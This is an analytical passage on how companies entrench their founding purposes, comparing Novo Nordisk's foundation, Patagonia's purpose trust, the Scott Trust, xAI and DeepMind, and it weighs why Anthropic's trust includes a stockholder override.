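An enforcer whose only power is to sue over breaches can no longer protect the original terms once others have lawfully amended them. A drafter who wants to entrench those terms therefore has to make amendments require the enforcer's consent as well.

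It is harder for a foundation to control a company in the United States than in parts of Europe, because federal tax law generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting stock.

The drawback of requiring a near-unanimous vote is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose 20 stockholders have equal votes and decide independently. Each is 95% likely to support a sensible repair to a trust and 60% likely to support a change that would weaken the trust for profit.

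| Threshold | Votes needed | Chance that the repair passes | Chance that the weakening passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 of 20 | Over 99% | 13% |
| 85% | 17 of 20 | 98% | 1.6% |
| 95% | 19 of 20 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 20 of 20 | 36% | Under 0.01% |

Raising the threshold from 85% to unanimity removes a danger that was already small, but makes the repair fail nearly two times in three. A single holdout could also demand payment for a vote. But real stockholders do not decide independently. If a change would enrich all of them, they may vote as a bloc, in which case even unanimity gives little protection.

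### Companies that adopted stricter terms

Several large Danish companies belong to industrial foundations, which have no owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company. The foundation can change its purposes or dissolve itself only if its directors agree unanimously, and other changes to its articles require two-thirds of their votes. The directors choose most of their own successors.

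Danish law adds an outside check. Under the act on commercial foundations (Retsinformation, 2025), a board needs the foundation authority's consent for any extraordinary step that might make it impossible to comply with the articles. Auditors must report significant breaches of the articles to the authority, so it does not have to rely on the directors to disclose them.

Novo's founders put control in a foundation in 1951, and the company's shares began trading in Copenhagen in 1974. Outside investors therefore knew when they bought shares that they would not control the company. In November 2024 the foundation's holding company had 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. Novo Nordisk explains in its annual report that amending the company's own articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented. If every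 share were represented, neither the foundation nor the other shareholders could pass an amendment alone, because the foundation would have too little capital and the others too few votes.

In November 2025, seven Novo Nordisk directors stepped down, including the chair, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, chair of the foundation that controls the company, took over. To allow this, the foundation suspended two of its governance principles, one of which called for an independent chair. The foundation's board explains in *Novo Group Governance Principles temporary exceptions* that the need for experienced leadership outweighed, at the time, the need for an arm's-length relationship. The foundation has entrenched its objects firmly, but its board could set aside these working principles when it saw a need.

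Even the foundation's articles allow it to give up control of Novo Nordisk in connection with a share issue or a merger, if its directors think this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Doing so takes two-thirds of the directors and the foundation authority's consent, which is a smaller vote than changing the foundation's objects requires. The drafters evidently foresaw that the company might need more capital than a controlling owner could supply. They probably did not plan to give up control, since the same articles forbid selling the shares that carry most of the votes. Unlike Anthropic's stockholders, Novo's investors cannot use this provision themselves.

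Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, adopted its structure in 2022, when the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, owned it. In a letter published by Patagonia, Chouinard announced that all the voting stock would go to the Patagonia Purpose Trust and all the non-voting stock to an environmental nonprofit, the Holdfast Collective. The voting stock makes up only about 2% of the shares (Fortune, 2022), so the trust has every vote but very little of the company's value.

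The trust can never sell its stock, according to Fast Company Middle East, and an independent "Protector" monitors and enforces its purpose. Because the trust holds all the votes, other stockholders cannot change the company's charter. But members of the family and their closest advisers oversee the trust, so it protects better against a future buyer than against the family changing its mind.

Chouinard said he could not be sure a buyer would keep the company's values, and that even well-meaning listed companies face too much pressure for short-term gain. He could reject both a sale and a listing because Patagonia did not need the money. An AI lab that must buy billions of dollars' worth of computing power has much less freedom to do so.

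The Scott Trust, which has owned the Guardian since 1936, had no outside investors either. Its trustees held all the shares in the paper's parent company. In 2008 they moved the shares to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, and wound up the old trust (Ponsford, 2008, *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years*). They did this, they said, because a non-charitable trust has a limited lifespan and a future change in inheritance tax could in theory threaten the paper's independence. The new company cannot pay dividends, and the trustees stated that its core purpose "cannot be altered or amended".

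The Guardian's trust changed its legal form completely, and this seems to have strengthened the commitment. The trustees had promised to protect the paper in perpetuity, but the original trust would eventually have expired. OpenAI has also argued that its mission justified changing its structure, but the Guardian's trustees could make that argument more convincingly because their change gave no investor a larger return.

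The Scott Trust company still owns the Guardian's publisher outright. Its purpose is fixed, but its directors have wide powers. Selling a significant part of the Guardian, merging it with another company or materially changing its business model requires the approval of 75% of them, according to the Scott Trust's governance framework (2025). On a board of 12, the normal maximum, nine directors would be enough, provided they believed in good faith that the step served the purpose. The group's boards can amend the framework by agreement, but the constitutional documents take precedence over it.

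| Company | Guardian of the purpose | What the strictest rule requires | Outside investors when it adopted the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation | Unanimous directors to change the foundation's objects, plus any legal requirements | None in 1951 |
| Patagonia | Purpose trust | The trust's agreement to change the company's charter | None |
| The Guardian | Trust until 2008, then a company | No change to the core purpose | None |

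A stricter structure can coexist with outside investors. At Organically Grown Company, an organic produce distributor, a perpetual purpose trust has voting control and preferred stockholders have no votes, according to a chart on the Oregon Legislature's website. A produce distributor needs far less capital than an AI lab, but Amazon and Google also invested in Anthropic without votes. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, so they had other reasons to invest and were perhaps more willing than an ordinary fund to go without control.

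An irrevocable trust may still be open to amendment. The Delaware trust agreement of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, has a section on irrevocability followed by one on amendment (Oversight Board, 2025). Irrevocability prevents a trust's creator from taking the property back, but it does not necessarily fix every term.

### xAI and DeepMind

A company can abandon its public commitments even if it has no override clause. Elon Musk's AI company xAI incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating a material positive impact on society and the environment. State law required an annual outside assessment and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. In May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its departure from its founding mission, xAI gave up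 this status, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

xAI had no trust or nonprofit with power over its board, so it had no guardian to override and no need for a failsafe. A reader who judged companies by their exit clauses would have found less to worry about at xAI than at Anthropic, although xAI's commitment lasted little more than a year.

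DeepMind's founders wanted a more binding structure and could not get one. Google bought the London AI lab in 2014. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on a book by Sebastian Mallaby, reports that Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make the lab independent. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* reports that the founders also suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's.

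Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) adds in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. This was much weaker than the arrangement the founders had asked for, because most of the board's members worked for Google, the owner they might need to restrain.

Some staff think DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and the new head of daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that three engineers described this as a shift of power to Google's headquarters. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps separate leadership and research autonomy.

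Once founders have sold a company, they need the buyer's consent to restrict it. Anthropic's founders avoided this problem by agreeing on an outside body with their investors in 2021, while they still had bargaining power. OpenAI's founders were even less constrained in 2015, because they had no stockholders who could refuse or ask for something in return. The premise that founders could have made a stricter commitment is therefore most convincing for OpenAI. Giving an outsider a veto over changes to its purpose would have cost the founders no investment at the time, though the outsider would have had lasting power over a new organisation whose needs were hard to predict.

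### Whether flexible constitutions last

Research on national constitutions suggests that rules which are easy to change need not collapse soon, contrary to what some critics assume. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) used data on when constitutions began and ended and what they contained to look for factors that raised the risk of their ending, which included wars and other crises. The wider project covers roughly 900 national constitutions since 1789. Only half last more than 19 years, according to the Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a summary of the book that followed. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution would have about a 3.6% chance of ending in any given year.

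Amendment difficulty is hard to measure, because a two-thirds vote is a serious obstacle in a divided parliament but a formality where one party has three-quarters of the seats. The researchers therefore estimated how easy each procedure was from how often countries with such procedures had amended their constitutions, allowing for other influences, rather than relying on the size of the required vote alone.

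*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) concludes that flexibility, detailed drafting and the involvement of many groups can each help a constitution endure. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's view that easy amendment helped Norway's constitution survive for 200 years. Only 14 of the roughly 900 constitutions ever enacted had lasted 100 years.

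The written rule may matter less than these findings suggest. Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions in 2015 and found that the features of the amendment procedure had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. A country's habits of amendment may matter more. Stable countries may also be more willing to adopt flexible rules, which would make flexibility partly a result of stability.

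These findings are difficult to apply to companies because they count an amended constitution as a surviving one. If Anthropic's stockholders had used their override to end the trustees' power to elect directors, the charter and the Trust Agreement would have survived by the same standard, even though the safeguard would have gone. How long a document lasts therefore tells us little about how long a particular commitment in it will last.

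The reason that rigidity is dangerous applies better to companies. People who cannot amend a rule may replace the whole arrangement, and companies have more ways of doing so than countries. They can merge or reincorporate in another state, and dissatisfied founders can leave and start a competitor, as Anthropic's did when they left OpenAI.

A safeguard that investors helped to negotiate might also last longer than one they resented, even if they insisted on an override. Constitutions that countries wrote under foreign occupation, when few groups took part, have tended to be less stable. This is only an analogy, and nobody has tested the idea on a comparable set of companies.

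### Investors' demands or doubts about the design

Anthropic's founders may have accepted the override because investors demanded it, or because they doubted that an untested trust would work. The negotiations are not public, so the evidence for either explanation is indirect.

The founders had a reason to make concessions. Morley and colleagues report that the founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and commercial success. On that view, a trust that scared investors away would have defeated its own purpose.

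Doubt about the design could also have been enough reason to include an override, depending on how the founders compared the dangers. Suppose they saw a 10% chance that the trustees would fail badly and a 5% chance that stockholders would misuse an override. If both would do the same harm, the founders should keep the override. If misuse would do three times as much harm, keeping it has an expected harm of 3 × 5% = 15%, compared with 10% for leaving it out. Sincere founders would then refuse an override unless they got something in return, such as investment. Anthropic's founders created the Trust partly to resist commercial pressure, so they presumably thought misuse by stockholders would do serious harm.

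Doubt about the design better explains the rising thresholds, because investors who wanted to protect themselves would have preferred to keep the lower ones. Investors' demands better explain the lawyers' decision to let stockholders enforce the Trust and the choice to let them use the override. Drafters who worried only about a faulty design could have required the consent of someone with no stake in the profits, as Novo's articles do. Delaware has no equivalent of the Danish foundation authority for purpose trusts, but the drafters could have appointed an independent person. They chose stockholders, which suggests that protecting stockholders was part of the aim.

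The 2026 changes are evidence that investors were not the only ones who wanted an override. Outside investors apparently lost their power over the Trust when Anthropic went public, and founders and employees gained power over it, according to Mowshowitz. If the founders had accepted an override only to satisfy investors, they could have tried to drop it then. Their views may have changed since 2023, but by 2026 they seem to have wanted a check on the trustees for their own reasons.

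Investors' demands cannot explain OpenAI's original terms, because it had no investors in 2015, but they became important later. In May 2025, Altman conceded that an ordinary corporate structure might make fundraising easier (Fortune, 2025). Even so, OpenAI attracted enormous investment in 2026 without giving stockholders an override. Anthropic was much smaller in 2023 and had an untested kind of trust, so its investors may have been less willing to invest without an override.
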